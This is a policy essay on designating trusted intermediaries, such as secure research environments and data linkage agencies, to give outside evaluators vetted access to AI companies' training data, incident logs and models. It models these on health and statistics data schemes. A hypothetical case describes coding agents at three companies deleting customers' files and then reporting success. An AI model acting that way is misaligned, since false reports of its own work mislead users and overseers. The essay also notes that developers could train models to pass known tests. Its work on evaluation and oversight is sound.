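# Trusted intermediaries for access to sensitive AI data and models

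## What a trusted intermediary does and why AI safety might need one

A trusted intermediary is a body that manages access to sensitive data when the organisation holding it will not give it directly to the people who need to use it. Health services and statistical offices have long relied on such bodies to let researchers study patient or tax records without taking copies. One proposal in AI governance is for a government to appoint a similar body to act as an intermediary between AI companies and the outsiders who check their safety claims. The companies keep much of the evidence for those claims private, including their training data, records of failures and security breaches, and the internals of their models.

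### Two requests

Suppose an outside evaluator (a person or organisation that independently assesses a company's models) wants to find out whether the company trained its latest model on dangerous biological material, such as papers on making a virus spread more easily. The evaluator can question the model and see whether it gives dangerous answers. But a poor answer could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that it has the knowledge but refuses to share it, or that the evaluator asked badly.

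The training data would help to settle this, and it would also let the evaluator check data filtering, a safeguard that many people now rely on. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls for shared filters that keep weapons-relevant text out of training data. It describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove once a developer has released a model for anyone to download. To check a company's claim that it filters, the evaluator has to search the dataset, or at least get a reliable estimate of how much weapons-relevant text the filter missed.

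Suppose that coding agents (AI programs that write and run software for a user) at three companies have each deleted a customer's files and then reported success. A safety researcher who wants to know whether the failures share a cause needs incident records from all three companies, detailed enough to show which model version was running. Bengio and colleagues think existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and call for information sharing even among competitors where safety requires it.

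Companies will probably refuse both requests, and not always for cynical reasons. The way a company collects and filters its data helps make its model good, and a competitor could copy it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and compromise of the model as companies' central worries. Licences can also prevent access, since a publisher that sold text for training may not have agreed to let anyone else read it. Incident logs can contain users' conversations, and *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, lists privacy as one of the three main risks of outside access. Biology data also poses a security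 risk, because someone who wants to build a weapon could use a list of the documents that got past the filter to find what to read.

Legal liability also gives companies a reason to withhold data. Some people who sent comments to NTIA wanted creators to be able to request access to training datasets and look for their own copyrighted work. Incident records could also become evidence in a lawsuit. (NTIA itself was more concerned about researchers, whom a company might pursue for breaching copyright or its terms of service.) An intermediary can help with most of these objections because it can keep secrets, remove names and enforce rules on users. It can do much less about liability, because finding copyrighted work in a dataset, for example, can still harm the company even if the intermediary handles the data carefully.

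### Three parties and four jobs

Each request involves a data holder, here usually an AI company, and a user, here the evaluator or the researcher. The intermediary sits between them and can do four jobs. It can hold the data, either by keeping a copy or by running the computers that store it. It can link data from several holders. It can decide who gets access by vetting both the person and the question. It can also check results before they leave, so that they do not reveal protected material. On the biology question, the intermediary might let the evaluator report that two documents in every million got past the filter but withhold the documents' titles.

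Several bodies can share this work. A company might keep its training set on its own machines, if only because the set is enormous, while an outside body approves each search and reads the results before release. Splitting the jobs limits how much any one body can leak or abuse, but it also adds delays because everyone involved has to wait for someone else.

An intermediary can also keep the evaluator's tests secret from the developer. Bengio and colleagues describe an ideal of "double-blindness", in which the evaluator cannot access the model's parameters and the developer cannot find out exactly which tests the evaluator ran. A developer that learned the tests could train its next model to pass them. Double-blindness is hard to arrange when the two parties deal with each other directly. A third party makes it easier, and software that neither side controls might too.

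### Linking records about models

In health research, linkage usually means joining records about the same person, such as a patient's hospital record and death certificate. Model linkage joins records that different organisations hold about the same model, model version, or model family.

In a version of the deleted-files example with invented numbers, each company sees the fault in about 12 of every 10,000 sessions. Company A blames its file-handling tool, company B blames careless instructions from users, and company C has no theory. An intermediary with all three sets of records could compare them by model version. It might discover that A and B both build on a model from a fourth firm, that C trained its own model partly on that model's outputs, and that products running on the previous version have the fault only once in 10,000 sessions. This would suggest, but not prove, that the fault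 came from something that changed between the two versions, since all three companies might also have updated the same outside software that week. The researcher would still have a lead that no single company's records could have provided.

Matching records is harder for models than for patients, because models have no agreed equivalent of a date of birth or the health number that patients have in many countries. A company can sell one model under several product names, or update it without changing its name, so somebody has to keep a register of which product ran which version and when. That register would itself be sensitive, because anyone who read it could work out who buys from whom.

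### Designation and private contracts

AI companies already give some outside evaluators access under private contracts. The company picks the evaluator, negotiates terms with it, and can decline to renew the contract. The Federation of American Scientists objected in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

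Under designation, by contrast, a government formally grants the intermediary's role to a named body, attaches conditions, and can withdraw the grant. The body then answers to someone other than the company whose data it handles, and it can apply the same rules to every company. Common rules matter most for linkage. A willing company can settle the biology question directly with an evaluator, but three rivals are unlikely to voluntarily sign compatible contracts with the same researcher, or to send their incident records to a body that one of them pays.

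Designating an intermediary does not oblige anyone to give it data, so a government could name one that no company ever uses. To avoid that, the government would need a law compelling disclosure or an incentive for companies to share data, such as protection from lawsuits over what they disclose. A designated body is also not automatically independent of the government that named it.

### How much access evaluators have had

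An evaluator's access to a model is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of the model's internal workings the evaluator can see. With black-box access, the evaluator submits inputs and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the internal workings, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the internal computation. How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. NTIA thought inputs and outputs might be enough to study whether a system discriminates unlawfully, while its commenters thought an assessment of malicious use could require far more.

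Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, turned this vocabulary into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which also cover the information and time an evaluator gets. They wanted to specify the "appropriate" access that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't define. A few months later, Hurel and colleagues used the levels in a matrix that rates the security risks of each kind of access.

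| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns about training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Ask questions, read answers and the model's written reasoning, switch safety filters on and off | Topics and sources left out, dual-use topics left in, subjects covered in later training | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also train the model further on the evaluator's own data, and see word probabilities | Same as AL1 | At least 20 business days |
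| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change the model's internal states, and train it towards a goal the evaluator sets | Detailed breakdown of the contents, and how the company selected and filtered them | More than 20 business days |

The training-data column has a gap at AL2. Charnock and colleagues describe a middle tier of disclosure, in which the company gives the share of its dataset that is dual-use (useful for both legitimate work and weapons) and estimates how much of that material got past its filters. They left this tier out of AL2 because no leading company appeared to have disclosed anything beyond AL1. Their most open tier, AL3, includes "controlled querying of datasets", where the evaluator runs searches under supervision. Hurel and colleagues also place the full training data at AL3, but put some descriptive information about it at AL2. At AL1, the evaluator with the biology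 question would learn little more than that the dataset includes virology, so they would need either a kind of disclosure that companies apparently had not made or the deepest level of access.

An evaluator can have deep access to a model without receiving a copy of it. Hurel and colleagues count possession of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as part of white-box access. But Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use many white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. This still carries some risk, because researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone, which is grey-box access.

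In practice, evaluators had very little of this by January 2026. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published evaluation reports and found that evaluators mostly had black-box access, received little technical information, could not verify much of what they received, and had days rather than weeks to work. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had about a week or less, while the Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. No outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. When METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wanted to know whether its results on an OpenAI model were consistent with the company's own, it received an assurance that they did not conflict. Government testers sometimes had better access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their safety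 filters and details of how they work. The survey covers only what companies and evaluators had made public, so some private arrangements may have allowed more access. However, a UK government paper from September 2025, cited by Hurel and colleagues, also found that evaluators "struggle to access the information they need".

Not everyone would conclude from this that a new institution is necessary. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" with tools that companies already have, such as restricted interfaces and non-disclosure agreements. They are probably right about access to the model. But their AL2 adds no requirements on training data beyond those of AL1, and an agreement between one company and one evaluator does not help the researcher with three sets of incident records. The case for an intermediary is strongest on those two points. Bengio and colleagues think secure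 infrastructure for audits can be built, but they see a gap between what is possible and what is in place.

### What governments have set up so far

No government appears to have designated a body to do all four jobs for AI safety data. A brief search in late 2026 found several partial matches, nearly all American, so it could have missed a European or Asian scheme.

The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), has very good access to AI models. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time The Next Web reported on it, often on versions of models that developers had stripped of safety guardrails. But the centre uses this access for its own tests and does not broker access for others. It also depends on voluntary agreements, and in May 2026 it still lacked permanent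 legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), resembles a trusted intermediary scheme more in its language than in its content. It designates models, rather than intermediaries, as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers who volunteer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and can help choose those partners. The partners get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, and are not asked to give researchers access in turn. The order's "clearinghouse" deals with software vulnerabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of public criteria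 for becoming a trusted partner. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

American states have concentrated on auditors. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law requiring third-party audits of large frontier developers, as MLex (2026) reported. California followed in September with rules for outside verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Connecticut's AI bill, which became law in May, included a pilot in which a state department could approve up to five independent verifiers, according to an April analysis for the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). State approval of named bodies is a step towards designation. But an auditor who checks one company's compliance is again a user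 of data, and a registry of auditors does not give them a dataset to search. A Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a clearinghouse that would go further, acting as a neutral party that accredits auditors and assigns them to companies. That covers part of the job of deciding who gets access, but none of the memo's four recommendations has the clearinghouse hold or link the companies' records.

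Several existing arrangements could serve as a template for the missing intermediary, and their supporters disagree about which to use. Trusted research environments let approved researchers work with data inside a secure computing system, and certified linkage agencies match records from different organisations. Data clean rooms use software that runs only the queries the parties have agreed on. Others would place evaluators inside the companies instead of creating a separate institution, or would start with a shared collector of incident reports. Most of these arrangements were developed for records about people, and it is unclear how well they would work for AI models, which can be copied, questioned and misused in ways that a hospital record cannot. The arrangements also differ in how secure they have proved, who ends up controlling them, and whether researchers get useful findings before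 the model they are studying is obsolete.

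## The case for a public custodian: trusted research environments

In a trusted research environment (TRE), approved researchers analyse sensitive data but cannot take it away. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has worked this way for more than twenty years. The English health service adopted the idea later, after two failed attempts to send patients' records to people who wanted to study them.

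### From sending data out to bringing analysts in

In 2013 and again in 2021, the National Health Service (NHS) planned to collect the family-doctor records of everyone in England, remove names and addresses, and pass copies to approved users. Patients and doctors objected both times, and by the end of 2021 about three million people had opted out of sharing their records. In *Better, Broader, Safer*, a review commissioned by the UK health secretary, Goldacre and Morley (2022) argued that the NHS was relying too heavily on removing names and on contracts with users to protect patients' records.

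People can often be identified from their records even after their names are removed. Someone who knows a woman's approximate age, where she lives and when she had her children can often pick out her record and read everything else in it. A contract forbids this but does not prevent it. The officials who approve each release know that, so they move slowly, and researchers give up on projects while they wait. Removing names and relying on contracts also protect people less as a scheme grows, because a fuller dataset makes people easier to identify and a longer list of users is more likely to include a dishonest one. Goldacre and Morley thought most users were trustworthy, but wrote that "the system must be resilient to untrustworthy users".

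Their remedy was to keep the data in one place and make the analysts come to it, on a platform where misuse is "obstructed, and easily detected". This supports wider access as well as security, because if less can go wrong, the people who review projects can approve them more often and more quickly. ONS has described a similar aim, to "maximise the use of the detailed data that ONS holds" while keeping it secure, according to HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework*. HDRS, the UK's newest health data body, took the same approach when it announced eleven projects in *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026). Researchers get access to linked records, but only in secure environments and with approval.

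Goldacre and Morley also wanted the platforms to be public and shared. They found that when an organisation runs a TRE only for its own staff, it drifts away from the open methods that earn public trust. They recommended two or three national TREs, because each additional one duplicates cost and risk, but having only one would let a single operator monopolise access and would mean that its failure affected everyone.

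Goldacre has a stake in TREs, since he directs the Bennett Institute at Oxford, which builds one called OpenSAFELY. But the government revived the 2021 plan by promising that researchers would see the data only inside a TRE. That is good evidence that TREs can win over sceptics, but it doesn't show how secure they are, which has to be judged from their record of breaches.

The same reasoning applies fairly directly to AI companies. An employee who lets an outside evaluator search the training data has the same worry as the NHS official. With a TRE, the company would have less to lose if the evaluator turned out to be dishonest, although the TRE would not make the evaluator more honest.

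### One project from application to publication

Most British TREs organise their controls under the Five Safes: safe projects, people, data, settings and outputs. To see how these work, suppose an economist wants to know whether people who finish an apprenticeship are less likely to claim unemployment benefit five years later. Answering this requires joining education records to benefit records.

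A researcher first chooses an approved environment, whose staff help her apply. Under the rules in the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, three members of a Research Accreditation Panel, at least one of them independent, then decide whether hers is a safe project. They consider whether it serves the public interest, whether it is ethical, and whether she needs the data she requested. She must also commit to publishing the results.

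The economist must also be accredited as a safe person. Draft criteria in the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation, which closed in October 2026, would require a degree that included research methods, or two years of applied research experience. She would also have to complete training, sign a declaration and agree to appear on a public register. ONS runs the usual course, which covers data security, personal responsibility and the basics of checking results for disclosure, according to the Bennett Institute's *The OpenSAFELY output checking service* (2023). Accreditation would last five years, but she could use it only for projects the panel had approved.

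Meanwhile, a separate team links the two sets of records and removes identifying details, which makes the data safer. The economist then logs in to a workspace (the safe setting) where she can view and analyse the records but cannot download anything. Under the draft criteria, she would have to be physically in the UK, and the environment would have to check for users who disguise their location.

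When she has a table for her paper, she asks for its release, and staff check that it is a safe output. OpenSAFELY documents this step unusually well. Results wait inside the secure system in a holding area called Airlock. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), the researcher first checks the files and fills in a form explaining what each one shows. Two trained checkers then independently mark each file approved, approved subject to change, or rejected, and nothing leaves until both approve it. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* adds limits on file types, file sizes and the number of rows in a table, which make it harder to smuggle out records disguised as results.

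The economist publishes, and the authority lists her project in its *Public Registers*, with her name and the data she used. If she breaks the rules, the authority can suspend or withdraw her accreditation, and she can appeal. If she knowingly or recklessly discloses information that identifies someone, she can go to prison for up to two years.

*The Five Safes*, the framework's website, advises data services to judge all five together. HDR UK calls them adjustable controls, so a service can make up for weakness in one by tightening another. A service must remove names and addresses in any case, but if it needs to keep very detailed records, it can admit fewer people or stop them from seeing the records at all.

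### Research without seeing the records

OpenSAFELY's designers assume that anyone who can browse detailed patient records can identify people in them, so they built a system that never shows researchers those records. Researchers write and test their code on their own computers, using dummy data that has the same structure as the real records but describes nobody. They then submit the code, which OpenSAFELY runs on the real records inside a secure data centre. They see only the resulting tables, graphs and error logs.

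Code written on dummy data cannot contain confidential patient information, so OpenSAFELY can publish it. The service logs every run publicly and requires researchers to release their code when they share results, and no later than a year after first running it on real records. Anyone can therefore check what an analyst did with the data, whereas other TREs typically publish only a list of approved projects. The Bennett Institute (2025) also thinks the method encourages researchers to decide what they are testing before they see any results.

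The British Medical Association and the privacy group medConfidential, which had objected to earlier plans for national data, both wrote to the health secretary in support of OpenSAFELY. Working in OpenSAFELY is less comfortable because researchers can't see the data and may not notice if half of it is miscoded. An experienced colleague guides new users through their first project.

### Designation in UK and European law

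The economist's project relies on the Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets public authorities disclose information for research on certain conditions. The information must first be processed so that nobody is reasonably likely to work out whom it describes. The UK Statistics Authority must also have accredited the project, the researchers and everyone who processes the data.

Accrediting these environments is the closest British equivalent to designating an intermediary. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments* listed 13 in August 2026. Five could only prepare data (by linking records and removing identities), three could only store it and give researchers access, and five could do both. In Scotland, three bodies divide these jobs to run a single national service. Applicants undergo a site visit and a review against an international security standard.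 Accreditation normally lasts up to five years, with regular reviews during that time.

The Act would not give an evaluator access to an AI company's data or models, because it covers only information that public authorities hold. It also excludes patient data held by health services, so OpenSAFELY operates under separate directions from the health secretary. Even for the data it covers, the Act allows authorities to disclose it but does not require them to.

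The EU's European Health Data Space regulation is much closer to what an AI scheme would need. Each member state must designate at least one "health data access body", which issues permits to researchers and lets them work in a secure processing environment, the regulation's term for a TRE. These bodies can also answer a question with statistics alone, without giving the applicant access to the records. Private companies are covered and must supply the data. Nobody knows yet how well these rules will work, because they don't apply until March 2029, according to SPMS's *Health data holders and the European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation* (2025), a leaflet from Portugal's health ministry.

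| | UK Digital Economy Act | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|
| Data covered | Public authorities' records, except health and adult social care | Health data held by public and private bodies, except the smallest firms |
| Must the holder supply it? | No | Yes, normally within three months of a request |
| Who approves a project? | Research Accreditation Panel | Health data access body |
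| Penalty for misuse | Up to two years in prison for disclosing identifying information | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for extracting personal data or trying to identify people |
| Penalty for withholding data | None | Daily fines, or up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |

Under the European regulation, a company also cannot withhold health data just because it contains trade secrets. The company has to identify which parts are secret and justify protecting them, and the access body then decides what protection to apply. If no safeguard can deal with a serious risk to the secrets, the body must refuse the researcher access. An AI company under a similar law would probably claim that every request carries such a risk, so the access body would need staff who could tell when that was true.

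### How two harmless numbers reveal a secret

Output checkers have to consider what a file reveals when combined with other outputs. Suppose an evaluator searches a company's training data for text about making viruses spread more easily and finds 37 documents. The evaluator repeats the search without one publisher's text and finds 36. Each number looks harmless alone, but anyone with both can work out that this publisher supplied exactly one matching document. They also learn that the company trained on the publisher's text, which the licence may require both sides to keep secret. Someone looking for dangerous material can then search one publisher's archive instead of the whole internet.

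Statisticians call this disclosure by differencing, and *Quantitative Data*, a guide to output checking, lists it as an inherent risk of tables of counts. Under British law it would be more than a commercial matter, because the Digital Economy Act's definition of "personal information" includes information about companies. In an accredited environment, the publisher's identity would therefore deserve protection much as a patient's does.

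One defence is to block any count below a threshold. The ONS research lab settled on ten in the early 2000s, when three was more common. According to *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, a simulation on random data had suggested that opportunities for differencing fall very rapidly once the threshold rises above five or six. That result is probably too reassuring here, because an evaluator chooses searches deliberately. Both 37 and 36 pass a threshold of ten, so the rule only works if the checker also applies it to their difference, 1, and withholds the second count.

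Minimum counts also hide important information when the subject is weapons. A health researcher can usually do without the exact number of patients in a very small group, but an evaluator testing a filter needs to know whether it missed nine documents or none, and "fewer than ten" covers both.

Rounding to the nearest five turns both 37 and 36 into 35, so the difference disappears. But a determined evaluator can recover it by widening the search to include, one at a time, harmless public documents that are certainly in the training data. With the publisher included, one extra document brings the count to 38, which rounds to 40. With the publisher left out, it takes two extra documents to reach 40, so the evaluator learns that the counts differ by one without seeing either exact count. Rounding also hides differences that matter. Two missed documents would round to zero, and an improvement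 that cut the misses from 37 to 33 would not show up.

The third defence is to review each query before it runs. A reviewer who has seen the first search can refuse the second because it differs only by leaving out one publisher. The reviewer has to refuse it regardless of the result. If they looked at the result and refused only when the difference was small, the refusal would reveal that the publisher had supplied a few matching documents.

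Query review takes a lot of work. If an environment has released 100 counts, reviewers have 4,950 pairs to compare, plus all the larger combinations. Software would have to do most of this, because the comparison has to cover every user in case two evaluators each hold one of the numbers. Review can also block legitimate work, since the quickest way to repair a filter may be to find out which publisher's documents got past it. A sensible compromise would be to give that detail to the company, which already knows its own suppliers, and release only the rounded total from the environment.

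These defences work better in combination, but all of them have drawbacks. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, guidance for British official statisticians, describes balancing confidentiality and usefulness as the field's biggest challenge.

### A version for training data

The design of a TRE for AI training data would have to come from these schemes. A government would start by passing a law that names an accrediting body and requires companies above a certain size to take part. The European rules are the better model for this, since the British Act does not compel anyone.

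Each company would then publish or file a description of its training data, including its size, source types, dates covered and filters applied. It would supply a dummy dataset of harmless documents in the same format so that evaluators could test their searches. It would also let the environment search both the unfiltered and the filtered data. If a search finds 5,000 hazardous documents in the unfiltered data and 37 in the filtered data, the filter removed about 99.3% of what that search can detect. The company would mark the licensed and secret parts and give its reasons.

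The accrediting body would need some assurance that this was the real training data. When training begins, the company could record a digital fingerprint of the dataset, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single document. A matching fingerprint would show that nobody had edited the data since, but the company could still have trained on other data as well.

A panel modelled on the British one, with at least one member independent of both the government and the industry, could approve evaluators and projects. For the biology question, the British criteria would need to add security vetting, because a degree and a course in statistics do not show that somebody can be trusted with weapons-relevant text. The company could object that a project endangered its trade secrets, but the panel would decide.

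The evaluator would work mostly as OpenSAFELY's users do, by testing a search on dummy data and then submitting it to run on the real data. But they would also have to read some of the documents. Patient records use standard codes for diagnoses, whereas a search of training data for dangerous virology will also turn up news articles and film scripts. Suppose a broad search finds 2,000 documents, and the evaluator reads a random 200 of them in a supervised room. If 20 turned out to be hazardous, the best estimate for the full set would be 200, with a margin of error from about 120 to 280. A training-data TRE therefore could not promise, as OpenSAFELY does, that no researcher ever sees a record.

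The environment could not publish the searches run in it either. A developer that saw them could remove only those phrases from its data, and a good search for dangerous papers would help someone who wanted to find them. The environment would have to keep the full log sealed for auditors and publish only the evaluator's name and the project's general purpose. This would remove much of the public scrutiny that made OpenSAFELY attractive to privacy campaigners.

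Researchers could take out only rounded counts, an estimate of how much the filter missed, with its margin of error, and a judgement on whether the company's claim about its filter was true. Titles, extracts, publishers' names and search terms would stay inside. Any software trained on the documents would also stay inside, because a trained model can carry traces of its data. One of the two output checkers should understand biological risks and the other statistical disclosure, since few people know both. The company could read the findings before publication to point out secrets, but could not veto them.

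Incident records need a separate arrangement. They take up far less space than training data, so a public custodian could reasonably ask for copies, with users' names and conversations removed as far as possible.

### If companies refuse to hand over the data

A company would almost certainly resist copying its training data to a government computer. The datasets are large, and a store that held several companies' data would be a major target for spies and thieves, whose leaks could not be undone. A law could compel the company to hand over a copy, but the company would fight the law for years.

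A public custodian can do most of its job without holding the data. Goldacre and Morley divide a TRE into three parts: ordinary computing and storage, specialised software for the type of data, and a "service wrapper" that handles permissions, output checks and activity logs. The company could provide the computing and keep the data on its own premises, while the public body ran the wrapper and decided who could search the data and which results could leave.

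There are precedents for this in health data. OpenSAFELY runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum, the two private companies that store most English family doctors' records. Goldacre told a conference that its tools "can be built in any data centre" (Clinical Trials Arena, 2024). The UK Statistics Authority's draft criteria would let a public authority process its own data for researchers if it had the expertise and accreditation. European countries will be able to designate "trusted health data holders", which run their own secure environments. These holders also assess applications for access to their data and propose a decision, but the access body does not have to follow it.

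These precedents only partly apply to AI, because the data holder is not usually the one under investigation. A study of asthma patients is unlikely to embarrass TPP. An AI company would be hosting an inspection of itself, and could watch the evaluator's searches, let the machines run slowly, or offer a cleaner dataset than the one it trained on. Accreditation would therefore have to be stricter. The public body should control the user accounts and logs, install its own software, and be able to check the dataset against the company's records of the training run without warning. The scheme should also omit the European provision that lets the holder assess applications first. That provision may save time when a hospital has spare expertise, but a company should not draft the decision on who gets to examine it.

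Funding disputes could also interrupt access. As of January 2026, OpenSAFELY had closed research access to the records held by Optum because Optum and NHS England had not agreed on funding. The closure was meant to be temporary, and OpenSAFELY's notice gives no sign that anyone was trying to obstruct research. Still, a service can lose access to a large share of its data when the host and the government disagree about who pays. An AI scheme would need to settle funding in advance, perhaps with a levy on the companies, and to fine a host for each day its environment was unavailable, much as the European regulation allows for late data.

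Under those conditions, an environment on company premises looks like the most realistic way to search training data, and it would be enough for the evaluator with the biology question. It would help the researcher studying the deleted files much less, because even if three accredited environments could each safely release a count of failures, somebody would still have to match the records across them.

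## The case for a certified linker: data linkage agencies

Somebody has to see all three companies' deleted-files records to match them, and the companies won't show them to each other. They can't simply anonymise the records first, because the details that make a record sensitive are often the ones needed to match it. In Japan, for example, privacy law let hospitals share medical records without patients' consent if they anonymised them. But as Terada explains in *A comparison of healthtech regulatory issues in North Asia*, researchers could not then analyse data across hospitals, because nothing in the files connected one hospital's records to another's.

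Records therefore have to be joined before they are anonymised, and whoever joins them may see more than any of the data holders can. Australia, South Korea and Japan all license bodies to do this work. The licence gives data holders some reason to trust an outsider with their records.

### Joining records without reading them

A linker does not have to see everything. Under the separation principle, the people who match records see only identifying details, and the people who analyse them see only the content. The Australian Bureau of Statistics, in *Separation principle*, illustrates this with a project that joins a state's cancer registry to records of subsidised medical services:

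1. Each data holder splits its records into two files. One has names, dates of birth, sex and postcodes, and the other has the medical details. Both carry the holder's own number for each person, called a local ID.
2. The holders encrypt the identifying files and send them to a linkage unit. The unit works out which local IDs belong to the same person and gives that person a project ID.
3. The holders send the medical files to a separate merging unit, which uses the matched IDs to join them.
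4. The researcher analyses a joined file that contains project IDs and medical details, but no names.

Suppose a woman is number 118 in the cancer registry and number 90432 in the medical services data, and the linkage unit labels her P7 for one project. The unit has her name but not her diagnosis, and the researcher receives her diagnosis under the label P7, without her name. The unit would give her a different label for another project, so researchers on the two projects could not use the labels to combine their files.

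Some information still gets through. The linkage unit knows that her details came from a cancer registry, so it can infer that she has had cancer. The researcher might recognise her from a rare diagnosis, which is why a joined file still needs the controls of a trusted research environment.

One organisation can handle both the identifying details and the content of a project's records if it divides the work so that nobody on its staff can see both. The Australian Bureau of Statistics also describes this arrangement. The Centre for Data Linkage at Curtin University separates the details from the content further. Boyd, Randall and colleagues write in *Population Data Centre Profiles* that data holders typically send the content directly to the researcher, so the linker never has it. AI companies would probably prefer the Curtin arrangement, because it doesn't create a central store of their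 failures.

Matching is easy when both files contain the same unique identifier, such as a tax number. Otherwise, the linker can build a linkage key from other details. An Australian government guide, *Deterministic linking*, gives the example of a John Smith whose key is MIHOH2597162, where the first three letters come from "Smith" and the next two from "John". If either file has a mistake in a detail used in the key, the keys differ and the linker misses the match. Someone could also identify the person from the key, so the guide recommends encrypting it.

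### Three ways to license a linker

Australia started with an administrative rule. In 2010 the heads of its government departments agreed that every research project joining federal data must have a named "integrating authority", which had to be accredited if the project was high-risk, according to the government paper *Integrating Authorities*.

The *Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* then created a legal licence for linkers. When a research or policy project under the Act joins sensitive, detailed records from two or more organisations, an accredited data service provider must do the joining. Personal information, trade secrets and unpublished information about an industry all count as sensitive. An official can waive the requirement by recording why the risk of substantial harm is low. The Act covers only data that federal bodies hold, so it would not apply to an AI company's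 own logs, but it does let licensed linkers handle commercial secrets.

An applicant for accreditation as a data service provider must have sound data governance, a qualified person in charge of it, and the ability to prevent unauthorised access and protect privacy. It must also be able to join complex datasets, remove identities and provide secure access. The Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Evidence Guidance for Accredited Data Service Provider applications* (2024) asks applicants to disclose conflicts of interest and foreign influence, and to show that the people who use data are separate from those who run its security. Applicants also describe their independent security assessments and audit programmes, but don't have to commission a new audit.

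Accreditation lasts five years and can come with conditions. Transitional rules on the Federal Register of Legislation (2022) brought the social services department into the scheme but barred it from providing secure access. The Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025) counted 14 accredited providers in September 2025. All were government bodies or universities, the only organisations that can apply.

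Accreditation has not always persuaded data holders. The review found that some agencies reassessed bodies that were already accredited. The Office of the National Data Commissioner's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) describes an agency that refused a request because it doubted whether an accredited user could handle the data, which is what accreditation is meant to establish. But the health department told the review that accrediting state linkage centres had given it the confidence to share Medicare's directory of patients with five states. Holders remain free to refuse, and by mid-2024 the Act had produced only one dataset, as iTnews reported in *Government data sharing law falls flat*. The Act expires on 1 April 2027 unless parliament intervenes, and the review recommended keeping it only with substantial changes.

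South Korea's rule is stricter and its licence is open to more applicants. Its privacy law covers records in which codes have replaced names (*Restriction on Combination of Pseudonymized Information*, translation published by Prighter). Only an institution designated by the privacy regulator or a ministry may combine such records from different holders for statistics, research or public archives. The combined data stays inside the institution until its head approves the release.

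Companies can be designated too. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's technology services arm, and the national statistics office were among the first, in November 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Samsung SDS and Statistics Korea Selected as Pseudonymized Data Integration Specialized Institutions*. By about early 2023 there were 23 designated institutions, and Asia Economy's list included technology companies from two retail groups. In February 2024 the regulator added the Road Traffic Authority, which can join accident records to welfare, medical and telecoms data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted PIPC Order Designating Road Traffic Authority as Specialised Agency*.

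Prighter's *Designation and Cancellation of Designation of Expert Data Combination Agency* lists the entry requirements: at least three full-time staff with privacy qualifications or experience, suitable premises and equipment, written procedures, adequate finances, and no published sanction in the past three years. The Korea Data Agency received a three-year term when it qualified in 2021, as Cha reported in *Korea Data Industry Promotion Agency Designated as Pseudonymized Information Integration Specialist Institution*.

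Korea also has a separate institution that manages the linkage keys. Under changes reported by Asia Economy, this institution can compare the keys first and tell each holder which of its records have a match, so that the holder sends only those. An AI company with 10,000 incident records might have to send only 60, but it would also learn that someone else had a record matching each one.

Japan certifies businesses to collect medical records, anonymise them and supply them to researchers. To be certified, a business must be able to anonymise medical data "properly and reliably", according to Jones Day's *Enactment of Next Generation Medical Infrastructure Act*. Hospitals notify patients and let them opt out, instead of asking each one for consent. An amendment that took effect in April 2024 also allows pseudonymised data, which keeps more detail. Official material from Japanese Law Translation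 describes links to public databases of insurance claims and nursing care. Japan certifies the users of pseudonymised data as well as the businesses that prepare it. The drug company AstraZeneca was the first to gain one of these certificates, according to Pharma Japan's *AZ Wins Certification to Allow Use of Pseudonymized Medical Info* (2025).

| | Australia | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
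| Who can be a licensed linker? | Government bodies and universities | Public bodies and companies | Certified businesses |
| When is one required? | For sensitive, detailed records from two or more holders, unless an official finds the risk low | For pseudonymised records from different holders | For medical records shared under the opt-out scheme |
| Who checks the user? | The regulator or a minister accredits the organisation | The linker approves each release | The government certifies users of pseudonymised data |
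| Must holders supply data? | No | No: the law controls how they combine it | No, though the government encourages it |

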